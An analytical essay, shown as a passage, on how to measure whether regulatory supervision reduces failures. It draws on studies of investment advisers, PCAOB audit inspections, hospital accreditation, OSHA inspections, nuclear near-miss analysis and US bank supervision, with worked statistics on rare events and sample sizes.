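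A complaint isn't proof of misconduct. At a conference, Reuter (2018, *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*) pointed out that a change of regulator could affect how often misconduct comes to light and how often innocent advisers come under suspicion. If state regulators had simply encouraged clients to come forward, complaints should have risen most where those regulators were strongest. Charoenwong and colleagues instead found the largest increase in states whose regulators had fewer staff, slower budget growth or lower salaries, and among firms far from the regulator's office. Advisers who had changed regulator were also less likely to face official action after a complaint, although that result was only weakly significant.

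The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Moving these firms gave the SEC more time for the firms it kept and gave the states more work, so the same law may have improved the comparison group. The researchers therefore treat the magnitude as suggestive. The study also compares a stronger supervisor with weaker ones, not supervision with none.

### Blocked access

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, must inspect every firm that audits companies registered with the SEC, including foreign firms. Some foreign governments forbid it to inspect auditors in their countries. Those auditors can serve as a comparison group because their governments, rather than the auditors themselves, blocked the inspections. Researchers must assume that, without inspections, audit quality would have changed in the same way in countries that allowed them and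 those that refused.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and allowed less manipulation of reported profits than auditors not open to inspection. The two groups showed no observable difference before the inspection regime began. The result held both in countries with a local audit regulator and in countries without one, which addresses the concern that countries allowing inspections might also have stricter regulators of their own.

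Two of the three measures are counts of bad news that rise when auditors do their job, like the corrected bank reports discussed earlier. None of them measures failure in the ordinary sense, such as investors losing money because a company's accounts were false. Some selection may also remain, since a company with something to hide could prefer an auditor that US inspectors can't visit.

### Plain comparison with statistical controls

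When no lottery, threshold or change in the law is available, analysts compare supervised firms with others and adjust for the differences they can measure. They must assume that no unmeasured difference affects failures. No test can confirm this, but analysts can check whether the result changes as they add controls.

US hospitals that treat Medicare patients must be either accredited by a private body or reviewed by a state agency. Most pay for accreditation. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-reviewed ones, using 4.2 million admissions in 2014. It adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for the hospital's size, teaching status, ownership and location.

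| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-reviewed | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.6) |

The researchers concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. The difference for medical patients had a p-value of 0.03, above the stricter limit of 0.0125 they had set because they were making four comparisons.

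*Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), Pellegrini's column for the American College of Surgeons, presents the same figures as good news for accreditation. Across more than 3 million medical patients, a difference of 0.4 percentage points amounts to 12,000 fewer deaths. If accreditation caused the difference, it prevented between about 3,000 and 24,000 deaths, given the interval. A result that misses the threshold for statistical significance isn't evidence of no effect. The mortality ratio of 0.96 is similar to the effect of an inspection reported in Arnold Ventures' summary of the OSHA trial.

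Pellegrini mainly objects that the hospitals were too different to compare. Of the state-reviewed hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the insurance claims the study used don't record how severe an illness was. Small hospitals also rarely perform four of the six operations studied, so the surgical result depends mostly on hip replacements.

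The two sides disagree about the direction of the bias. Lam and colleagues expected hospitals with more money to choose accreditation, which would make accreditation look better than it is, while Pellegrini expects accredited hospitals to have sicker patients, which would make it look worse. Without data on how sick the patients were, nobody can tell which bias is larger. The difference in hospital size is easier to deal with, because the sample included 1,216 accredited and 987 state-reviewed hospitals with fewer than 100 beds. Comparing only those would avoid guessing how a small hospital's results would change if it were ten times larger.

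More studies of the same type won't necessarily give a more reliable answer. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 15 studies reporting better clinical outcomes with accreditation, 5 reporting no benefit and none reporting overall harm. If many of these studies share the same selection bias, the majority could be wrong in the same direction.

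Even with perfect adjustment, the study could not show whether supervision works, because both groups of hospitals are supervised. State agencies inspect the hospitals without accreditation, which can expect a visit every year, while accrediting bodies must visit only every three years. Similar outcomes could mean that both kinds of oversight are useless or that both work equally well.

### One more inspection, or a regime at all

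Most studies measure only the marginal effect of supervision, which is what one more inspection achieves where a regime already exists. This is the effect a government needs to know when deciding whether to hire more inspectors. To decide whether to create a regime, it needs to know the total effect, which also includes what firms do because an inspector might come and the rules they follow without a visit.

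Suppose workplaces would have 100 injuries a year without a regime, inspectors visit one workplace in ten, and a visit prevents a tenth of the injuries there. The regime's effect on unvisited workplaces could vary.

| If the regime itself | Injuries without a visit | Injuries with a visit | Ratio from a lottery | Ratio for the whole regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes firms more careful | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
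| Changes nothing | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Makes workers and customers less watchful | 110 | 99 | 0.90 | 1.09 |

A lottery produces the same result in all three cases because both groups are already under the regime. Levine acknowledged to Congress that the method doesn't measure the effect of the threat of inspection or of rules that firms obey anyway.

Johnson and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the threat of inspection. They compared uninspected workplaces just above OSHA's main cutoff, where inspections were more likely, with uninspected workplaces just below it. Injuries were the same on both sides, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 12% either way. But OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the inspection list until an inspector arrived, so managers had little reason to respond. The result doesn't show how they would behave if they knew no inspector could ever come.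 The 1989 study of manufacturing plants, which found that accidents responded to the likelihood of inspection, points to a larger total effect.

Inspecting auditors also seems to improve their work more than the threat of inspection alone. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies without a US listing, in 55 countries, whose auditors were registered with the PCAOB. The auditors' first inspections produced this added improvement in their work for these companies. This is again a marginal effect, whereas Lamoreaux's comparison of open and closed countries includes the effect of the threat and so comes closer to the total.

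The adviser study measures more than the effect of a single examination, because moving to a new supervisor changed who examined a firm, how likely an examination was and who followed up on complaints. The legal duties stayed the same, so the study helps separate the effect of supervision from the effect of the rules. But every adviser who moved still had a supervisor, so removing supervision entirely could have a larger effect.

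A marginal effect can also be short-lived. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined admissions at 1,984 hospitals in the weeks around surprise visits. According to Lam and colleagues, mortality was lower for patients admitted during the week of the visit, then returned to its earlier level. By contrast, the fall in injuries after Cal/OSHA's inspections lasted at least five years.

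The effect of one more inspection also depends on where it takes place. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors to the workplaces where visits were expected to do the most good. Multiplying an average effect by the number of new inspections would therefore understate their benefit if they are well targeted, and could overstate it if they are not.

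A regulator could measure the effect of the threat of inspection by randomising each firm's chance of a visit and telling the firm what that chance is. For example, it could tell half of its firms that they have a 50% chance of a visit this year and the other half that they have a 5% chance, then compare the two halves, including the firms it didn't visit. To come closer to the total effect, it could introduce a new regime in stages and choose by lottery which firms join first, though firms still waiting might start to prepare early. Both designs need many firms. OSHA's trial included more than 13,000 workplaces and still narrowly missed statistical significance.

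## How much a small number of failures can show

Bank collapses and catastrophes are much rarer than workplace injuries, so an analyst may have to compare firms using five failures, or none. How much such a record can show depends on how much the count could vary by chance.

### The Poisson model

Statisticians usually describe that luck with the Poisson distribution, which also produced the expected numbers for the 100 identical firms earlier. If failures happen at a rate of λ per firm-year and a group has t firm-years of exposure, we expect λt failures, and the chance of exactly k is

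P(k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k ÷ k!

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) applies the model to construction firms. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 working hours, which is roughly what 100 people work in a year. A firm with a true rate of 1 has a 37% chance of no injuries over that many hours, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of more. It would be ordinary for such a firm to have no injuries one year and two the next, even if its true rate stayed the same.

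The model assumes that the failure rate stays constant over time and that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. Firms can differ in how safe they are. If their failures are independent, the total for a fixed group still follows the model, with the group's average rate as λ.

### A record with no failures

Suppose a supervisor has overseen five firms for three years and none has failed. That makes 15 firm-years, and the chance of a clean record is e^(−15λ). At a rate of 20% a year this is e^(−3), or 5%. Higher rates make a clean record even less likely, so 20% is the upper 95% limit on the true rate. Because e^(−3) is so close to 5%, the same shortcut works for any exposure:

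upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ exposure

This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in more than 30 operations. Fifteen firm-years are too few for this shortcut if we treat each one as a trial that ends in failure or survival. The exact limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18%. Bland (2013), in *Detecting a single event*, uses the upper end of a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and raises the limit to 22%. By any of these methods, the true failure rate could be as high as about one firm in five each year.

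The supervisor would need 300 firm-years without a failure to bring the limit down to 1% a year. That would take 60 years with five firms, or 25 years with a dozen.

The limit is a worst case, so it makes a poor estimate of the actual rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits overstates the risk even more. Suppose 300 firm-years contain none of ten different kinds of failure. The rule gives a limit of 1% a year for each kind, and adding these suggests that the total rate could be as high as 10%. But at that rate we would expect 30 failures, and there were none. Applying the rule once, to failures of any kind, gives the correct limit of 1% a year.

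### Five failures against none

Now suppose an unsupervised group has the same exposure as the supervised group, and all five recorded failures occur in the unsupervised group. The approximate interval used earlier for a rate ratio doesn't work here, because it involves dividing 1 by each group's failure count, and the supervised group's count is zero.

There is an exact alternative. As *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) explains, if two groups have the same failure rate, each failure falls in one of them with a probability equal to that group's share of the exposure. The analyst doesn't need to know the rate itself. With equal exposure, each failure is like a coin toss, and the chance that at least x of n failures fall on the unsupervised side is the sum, from x to n, of the binomial probabilities that *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017)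 sets out:

p = Σ (n choose j) × 0.5^n

If each failure was equally likely to be a supervised or an unsupervised firm, the probability that all five would be unsupervised is 0.5^5, or about 3%, which is slightly below the usual 5% threshold. If one of the five had been supervised, the relevant probability would have been that of one or fewer supervised failures, which is 19%. Testing for a difference in either direction would double the 3% to 6%.

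Unequal exposure changes the answer considerably. If the unsupervised firms had three quarters of the firm-years, all five failures would occur among them by chance alone 24% of the time (0.75^5).

The same method works for the example of two companies in Hallowell and colleagues' paper. One has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours and the other has 24 in 6 million, which gives rates of 1.4 and 0.8 per 200,000 hours. Hallowell and colleagues call the two records indistinguishable because, they say, the second company's range of likely true rates fits entirely within the first's. The 95% intervals they give, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, only overlap. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant, but the exact test supports their conclusion. If both companies had the same true rate, we would expect the first, with 14% of the hours, to have 4.4 of the 31 injuries, and it would have 7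 or more about 13% of the time.

With few failures, only a very uneven split passes the test.

| Total failures, equal exposure | Least uneven split with a one-sided p below 5% | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 32 to 18 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 59 to 41 | 0.69 |

If supervision halves the failure rate, a study with five failures has only a 13% chance of producing the five-to-none split needed for a significant result. That split makes supervision look perfect, so significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the effect. The upper 95% limit on the rate ratio is then 0.82, which means supervision could still be preventing less than a fifth of failures.

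### How many firm-years a comparison needs

An analyst can work out in advance how much exposure a study needs. The answer depends on the two failure rates and on the study's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For two groups with equal exposure, the power calculation in OriginLab's *Algorithms (PSS: Two-Sample Poisson Rate Test)* simplifies to

firm-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)²

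Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a fall from 2% to 1% a year, each group needs 7.85 × 0.03 ÷ 0.01², or about 2,350 firm-years. A one-sided test needs fewer, between 1,716 and 1,964 in the tables in *SSiz2Counts Tab*, depending on the method. The tables also show that if both rates are ten times lower, the study needs ten times the exposure.

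The required number of failures, by contrast, depends only on the rate ratio. The next table uses an assumed failure rate of 2% a year without supervision.

| True rate ratio | Firm-years per group | Expected failures in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 740 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2,350 | 71 |
| 0.8 | 17,700 | 640 |
| 0.95 | 306,000 | 12,000 |

A study of twelve firms, split into two groups of six, would need almost 400 years to detect a halving of the failure rate. Even banking has too few failures to answer some questions. Two of the 4,487 US banks that the FDIC insured at the start of 2025 failed that year, a rate of 0.045%. If a reform covered a random half of today's 4,336 banks and cut their failure rate in half, a study would need about 49 years at that base rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

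Small changes in annual totals are just as hard to interpret. Sanneh (2026), in *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*, describes the rise from two failures in 2025 to five in 2026 as a modest uptick. If exposure and the underlying failure rate were the same in both years, at least five of the seven failures would fall in 2026 about 23% of the time by chance.

### Failures that come together

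These calculations treat failures as independent, but bank failures tend to cluster in crises. *List Of Failed Banks* quotes FDIC figures of 570 failures from 2001 to 2025, an average of about 23 a year. Nearly 400 of them came between 2009 and 2011. If the rate had been constant, the chance of no failures in a given year would have been about one in 8 billion, but there were none in 2018, 2021 or 2022.

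Failures that share a cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures. Suppose the five unsupervised firms in the earlier example all failed because they had lent to the same property developer. Their failures then count as one event, and the chance of one event falling on the unsupervised side is 50%, compared with 3% for all of five independent failures.

A record with no failures loses even more of its value if firms fail only in crises. Following five firms for three years then provides only three years of evidence about crises, even though it adds up to 15 firm-years. With three years of evidence, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one crisis a year, which rules out almost nothing.

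Analysts can allow for clustering by estimating how much more the counts vary than the Poisson model predicts. If the variance of each group's count is four times its mean, the study needs four times the exposure, or 9,400 firm-years instead of 2,350. But analysts can't estimate that variance from quiet years alone. The study needs to cover at least one crisis, preferably several, with both groups of firms going through each.

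### When one event outweighs the rest

A failure rate also doesn't reflect how severe the failures are. Suppose ordinary failures happen once per 100 firm-years and cost $10 million each, while catastrophes happen once per 1,000 firm-years and cost $10 billion each. Ordinary failures then cost an average of $100,000 per firm-year and catastrophes cost $10 million, so catastrophes account for 99% of the expected harm.

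A study covering 100 firm-years has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe. If it contains none, the average harm it records per firm-year will be about a hundredth of the true average. If supervision halved ordinary failures but had no effect on catastrophes, the study would probably show a rate ratio near 0.5, although expected harm had fallen by only 0.5%.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often failures happen, but not on how bad they are. Where the worst case matters most, analysts need evidence about how close firms have come to it.

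### Counting near misses in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has collected such evidence since 1979. Its staff review the event reports that nuclear plants must file and calculate how close each serious event came to damaging the reactor core. The NRC's page on its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two versions of the calculation. For an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the staff estimate the chance that core damage would follow, given whatever equipment had also failed. If a safety system was faulty but was not needed during that time, they estimate how much the fault increased the chance of core damage while it lasted.

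An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. The NRC calls it important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000. NRC staff screened 165 event reports from 2024, analysed 24 and found nine precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a failed emergency generator for which the plant had filed no event report.

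The decade from 2015 to 2024 had 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72, but a plain count would have given all 74 the same weight.

However, the method relies on a detailed model of how accidents unfold at each plant, and its results are only as accurate as that model. The number of precursors also doesn't compare plants well, because the threshold for events that could start an accident varies between them. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in 2024 had an estimated 6 in a million chance of leading to core damage, but it didn't count as a precursor because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million. A power loss at South Texas did count, at 4 in a million. The count also depends on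 supervision, since eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings.

Hunter found no significant increase in precursors over the decade, either overall or in any subgroup, and takes this as a sign that NRC oversight remains effective. That conclusion is too strong because every plant in the data is under the NRC, which leaves no comparison group, and because a test on only 74 events can miss a large change. In a simple comparison of the two halves of the decade, precursors would have to rise from 28 to 46, about 64%, before the difference became significant. Emergency generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years, equal to the highest three-year total on record, but the trend test for that group wasn't significant either.

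### Whether minor incidents predict major ones

Counting near misses could make small studies far more powerful. If every failure came with 50 near misses and supervision halved both, a study that counted near misses would need 47 firm-years per group instead of 2,350. But this works only if supervision reduces failures and near misses by the same proportion.

The idea that minor and serious incidents rise and fall together goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents in the 1930s. He proposed a "safety triangle" of 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major one. Nobody can check the figures because the original data are no longer available. Critics argue that many fatal accidents happen without warning from smaller ones. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* notes that many industries still use the theory,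 and cites a statistical study of workplace accidents that supports it.

The largest test, Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), used records from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012. It estimated how much each additional incident at a mine in one year multiplied the odds of a fatal accident there the following year. Yorio and Moore first estimated this for each kind of incident separately, then adjusted for the other kinds and for hours worked.

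| One more incident of this kind | Odds of a death next year | After adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 (1.05 to 1.82) |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02) |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (0.98 to 1.04) |
| Reportable event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 (1.01 to 1.03) |

Most of the apparent link reflects the size of the mines, since a mine with more working hours has more incidents of every kind. After adjustment for size, ordinary injuries had almost no predictive value, but disabling injuries and events without injury still had some. Mines have to report those injury-free events, such as explosions, roof falls and floods, because they are dangerous in themselves, so they are more like the NRC's precursors than like minor accidents.

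Hallowell and colleagues analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction firms and found that 96–98% of the variation in injury rates was random. They also found no association between injury rates and deaths, and inferred that policies which reduce ordinary injuries may not prevent fatal ones. With so few deaths at ten firms, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate association. Still, the mining study also suggests that ordinary injuries are a poor guide to deaths after adjustment for hours worked.

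The evidence therefore favours counting only near misses that could have become the failure being studied, and weighting them by how close they came. Near misses that predict failure may still not be a good measure of supervision. Inspectors could persuade a mine to fix the roof supports that cause most of its reportable roof falls but overlook a gas leak that could kill everyone underground. An analyst can check for this only in an industry with enough near misses and failures to measure the effect of supervision on both.

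### Updating on a short clean record

A significance test gives the chance of seeing a record if supervision has no effect. Many readers want to know something else, which is how likely it is that supervision works given the record. Bayes' rule provides an answer, but it requires a starting belief, known as a prior:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the record if supervision works ÷ chance of the record if it doesn't)

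Take the five firms with 15 clean firm-years again. Suppose similar unsupervised firms are known to fail at a rate of 2% a year, and a reader thinks it equally likely that supervision halves this rate or does nothing. The chance of a clean record is e^(−0.15), or 86%, if supervision works, and e^(−0.30), or 74%, if it doesn't. The ratio is 1.16, so the reader's belief that supervision works should rise from 50% to 54%. A sceptic who started at 20% would end at 23%.

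A failure would be much stronger evidence than a firm-year without one. Each failure is half as likely if supervision works, so it would halve the odds that supervision works, and it would take 69 firm-years without a failure to restore them. One failure among the five firms would have lowered the first reader's belief that supervision works from 50% to 37%.

Because short records change beliefs so little, the choice of prior largely determines the conclusion. Some analysts try to avoid the choice by using "noninformative" priors, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that these can lead to conflicting conclusions when there are no events. For the 15 clean firm-years, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 6.7% a year, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 3.3%.

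The paper also warns against using the upper 95% limit as a cautious estimate in later calculations. A government that planned around the 20% limit would expect three failures among the same five firms over the next three years, even though it saw none in the last three. The paper instead recommends building all the available information into the prior. For a new regime, that includes the measured effects of supervision in other industries, which should get less weight the more those industries differ from the one in question.

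## What the record of bank supervision shows

Banking has the longest record from which to build such a prior. American states began supervising banks two centuries ago, and thousands of banks have failed in crises since then. But governments have left very few banks entirely unsupervised, so nearly every study compares banks under more supervision with banks under less.

### States without a bank supervisor

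*The Evolution of Bank Supervision* (Mitchener and Jaremski, 2014) dates each US state's first bank supervision agency. Before 1830 only Massachusetts and New York had one, although about 313 banks were operating in 23 other states. By 1890, 18 states had an agency. Indiana, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and South Carolina, all old states, still had none.

Failure rates in neighboring states with and without bank supervision are hard to compare because each state chose when to begin, and bank failures drove the choice. Mitchener and Jaremski estimated that a 10% higher rate of bank closures nearly doubled the chance that a state without an agency would create one in a given decade. Six states acted within three years of a banking panic in 1837, six more within four years of the crises of 1890 and 1893, and another 17 between 1907 and 1914. Pennsylvania's first superintendent wrote in 1893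 that earlier supervision would have halted the state's recent failures in time.

Comparing failure rates between states would make supervision look harmful, because the states with supervisors were often those whose banks had failed. Supervision would look helpful if we compared one state's failure rates before and after it began, because states tended to create agencies just after a panic, when failures would have fallen anyway. Mitchener and Jaremski try to explain why states adopted supervision, and they do not estimate its effect on failures.

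Banks in states without a supervisory agency still had some oversight. In Indiana, a group of banks agreed in 1834 to guarantee each other's debts, and a board made up mostly of their presidents supervised every member. None of them failed in the panics of 1837 and 1839. By 1890, 27 states had laws that made shareholders of a failed bank pay an additional amount, up to the value of their shares. Some official supervisors, meanwhile, had little power. New York's early commissioners examined banks every quarter but could close an unsafe one only if it had broken a particular provision of the banking law. Even a perfect comparison of states with and without an agency would therefore have understated the difference between supervision and none.

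### State supervisors in the Great Depression

By 1929 every state had a bank supervisor, but supervisors' powers and resources varied widely. The OCC supervised all national banks in the same way. *Are Prudential Supervision and Regulation Pillars of Financial Stability?* (Mitchener, 2006) reports that 7,429 state banks and 2,011 national banks failed between 1929 and 1933. The average annual failure rate was 10.2% for state banks and 6.8% for national banks, a national-to-state ratio of 0.67.

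That ratio somewhat overstates the national banks' advantage. The state figures include banks that closed temporarily, while the national figures include only those that went into receivership. State banks were also smaller, with average deposits of $1.6 million compared with $2.9 million at national banks, and followed different rules on capital, reserves and branches.

Mitchener instead used the national banks to measure local conditions. If a collapse in farm prices ruined borrowers in Iowa, it hurt national banks there too, but Iowa's choices about supervision applied only to its state banks. The model has this form:

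state banks' suspension rate = effects of state supervision and rules + b × national banks' failure rate in the same state and year + other factors

The estimate of b was about 1, so in states where national banks failed at a rate one percentage point higher, the suspension rate for state banks tended to be about one point higher too. Adding the national bank failure rate to the model raised the share of the variation it explained from 7% to 75%. It also cut the estimated benefit of the most effective supervisory power from 5.4 to 3.4 percentage points, so a study without this control would have credited supervisors with the effects of local conditions.

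Some states let their bank supervisor liquidate a bank without waiting for a court to appoint a receiver. In Mitchener's fuller model, the suspension rate in these states was 3.6 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.6 to 5.7). The average rate across all states was 11.0%, and about 60% of states had granted the power, which implies rates of roughly 9.6% with it and 13.2% without it, a ratio of 0.73. Mitchener suggests that quick liquidation limited the spread of trouble to other banks and left managers with less hope of leniency.

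States had lengthened supervisors' terms of office to protect them from governors, but each extra year went with a bank suspension rate 1.6 points higher. Mitchener's explanation is that bankers had more to gain from lobbying a supervisor with a secure job. In Florida, bankers gave the state comptroller and his examiners unsecured loans, and the comptroller readily granted new bank charters.

The number of examiners made no clear difference to the number of suspensions, even though states ranged from 1.5 to 76 banks per examiner. With 20 more banks per examiner, the expected change in the suspension rate lay between a fall of 1.5 points and a rise of 0.8. But examiners may have limited the size of the failures. Where each examiner had ten more banks to cover, the share of deposits in suspended banks was about 10% higher, although the evidence was weak (a p-value of 0.07). Mitchener suggests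 that states with few examiners may have sent them to the largest banks first, and that vigilant examiners may have added to the number of suspensions by closing more weak banks.

The main weakness is that states chose their supervisors' powers. Mitchener tested whether earlier politics and bank failures could explain the results for rules such as reserve requirements, but made no equivalent correction for the powers. The benefit of liquidation authority was still 3.2 points after adjusting for each state's failure rate in the 1920s, which is reassuring.

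### Banks that rank high in a small district

In modern data, troubled banks get more attention from supervisors, so a simple comparison would suggest that supervision causes trouble, according to Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, worked around this problem by using the 12 regional districts through which the Federal Reserve supervises banks' parent companies.

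The district boundaries date from 1913, and banking has moved since. At the end of 2014 the largest banking company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A company that would be unremarkable in New York could therefore be the most important one in St Louis. According to supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014, companies in roughly the top five of their district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, condition and rating would predict.

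The researchers matched each of these top-ranked companies with two similar companies that were in other districts and not among the largest there. The matched sample runs from 1991 to 2014 and contains 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked companies. On average, the top-ranked companies were fourth in their district, while their matches were between tenth and eleventh.

Earnings at the top-ranked companies were 40% less volatile. Their share of troubled loans was 0.48 percentage points lower, or about a quarter below that of their matches, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The gaps were widest in downturns. The top-ranked companies were about as profitable as the others and grew no more slowly. Closer examination tends to uncover bad loans, so the real difference in loan quality may have been larger than reported.

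Hirtle and colleagues could not use failure as an outcome because hardly any of these companies failed. Instead, they estimated how far earnings would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, to wipe out a company's capital. On this measure, 20% more supervisory hours made a company safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. Whether that means fewer failures depends on how well ordinary swings in earnings predict a collapse.

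The matching also removed the largest banks, because no lower-ranked company elsewhere resembled them. The biggest top-ranked company left in the sample had just under $100 billion in assets. A company that dominates its region may also be safer for reasons other than supervision, such as loyal depositors. The researchers tried to account for this by matching companies on their share of local deposits, but they acknowledge that such advantages are hard to measure.

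Studies with other designs have had similar results. Hirtle and colleagues cite work by Rezende and Wu, who compared banks on either side of a threshold that determines how often examiners must visit. Banks examined more often had higher profits and lower loan losses.

### A district that lost its supervisors

The closest thing to no supervision in modern times resulted from an office move. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were lenders that specialised in home mortgages, and regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983 the regional bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Thirty-seven of its 48 supervision staff resigned rather than relocate. Two field agents remained to supervise almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

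*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) describes supervision as "essentially switched off" for many of these thrifts for about two years. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and the decision was unrelated to the condition of the region's lenders. Federally chartered thrifts still had to follow the same rules as those elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of supervisors from the effect of rules.

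After the move, thrifts in the district increased their risky property investments by 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets relative to thrifts elsewhere, and the gap had passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's thrifts also grew 15–21% faster. Their reported capital rose, but only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill. Their core capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other thrifts, a large drop when the average thrift's official capital was only about 3.5% of assets. The increase in risk-taking stopped in early 1986, when other districts lent the region 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign.

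Much of the region depended on oil, so an energy boom and bust might have produced the same pattern. Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, since neither produced much oil, and still found the increase. They also found it when they left out Texas. Similar commercial banks in the district had different supervisors and showed no such change.

Failures were harder to count because officials had to close insolvent thrifts, and the district had hardly any officials left. Kandrac and Schlusche used thrifts in the rest of the country to estimate how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure between 1983 and 1990, then applied those estimates to the extra risk in the district. The estimated odds of failure were 30% higher, which raises the probability from 26% to about 31%. This gives supervised thrifts a rate ratio of about 0.84.

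The researchers estimate that this increase amounts to roughly 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. They seem to have reached 24 by applying a 5-percentage-point increase to almost 500 thrifts. But they measured risk-taking only at the roughly 170 thrifts with federal charters, where the same increase would mean 8 or 9 additional failures.

The loss of supervisors also delayed closures. Thrifts that failed in the district were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier. The insurer's loss on a failed thrift, as a share of the thrift's assets, was 48 percentage points higher in the district than elsewhere, or about 30 points higher after adjusting for differences between thrifts and local economies. Commercial bank failures in the region were not clearly more expensive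 than usual.

All of this evidence comes from one event in one region, so the hundreds of thrifts are not hundreds of independent tests. Supervision also continued at a reduced level. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, though many of those that remained lasted less than a day. Managers could also expect the supervisors to return, so a permanent withdrawal might have had a larger effect.

### Strict and lenient examiners in the 2008 crisis

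*Supervising Failing Banks*, a 2025 paper by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, uses confidential records of all US commercial bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. It covers what examiners know about failing banks, what they do about them, and what happens when they are stricter.

To test what examiners know, the researchers used a measure called the area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bank that later failed had a worse score than a randomly chosen bank that did not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The presentation of *Supervising Failing Banks* gives these results for banks that the researchers had not used to fit the model:

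| Predictor | Failure within a year | Failure four to five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners' ratings | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Financial statements | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Supervisors' ratings predict bank failure within a year extremely well, but partly because the officials who give a bank the worst rating may soon close it. Four to five years ahead, a bank's own accounts predict failure better, particularly if its lending has grown quickly. The researchers conclude that ratings react to trouble that has already begun.

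Examinations more than double in frequency and length as a bank approaches failure. Banks often correct their accounts after an examination, and these corrections explain up to half of the decline in failing banks' capital ratios over their last five years. More than 80% of the banks that failed had first received a public enforcement order, compared with 35% of other banks. Officials decide when to close a failing bank, almost always on a Friday, and a run by depositors very rarely forces the decision.

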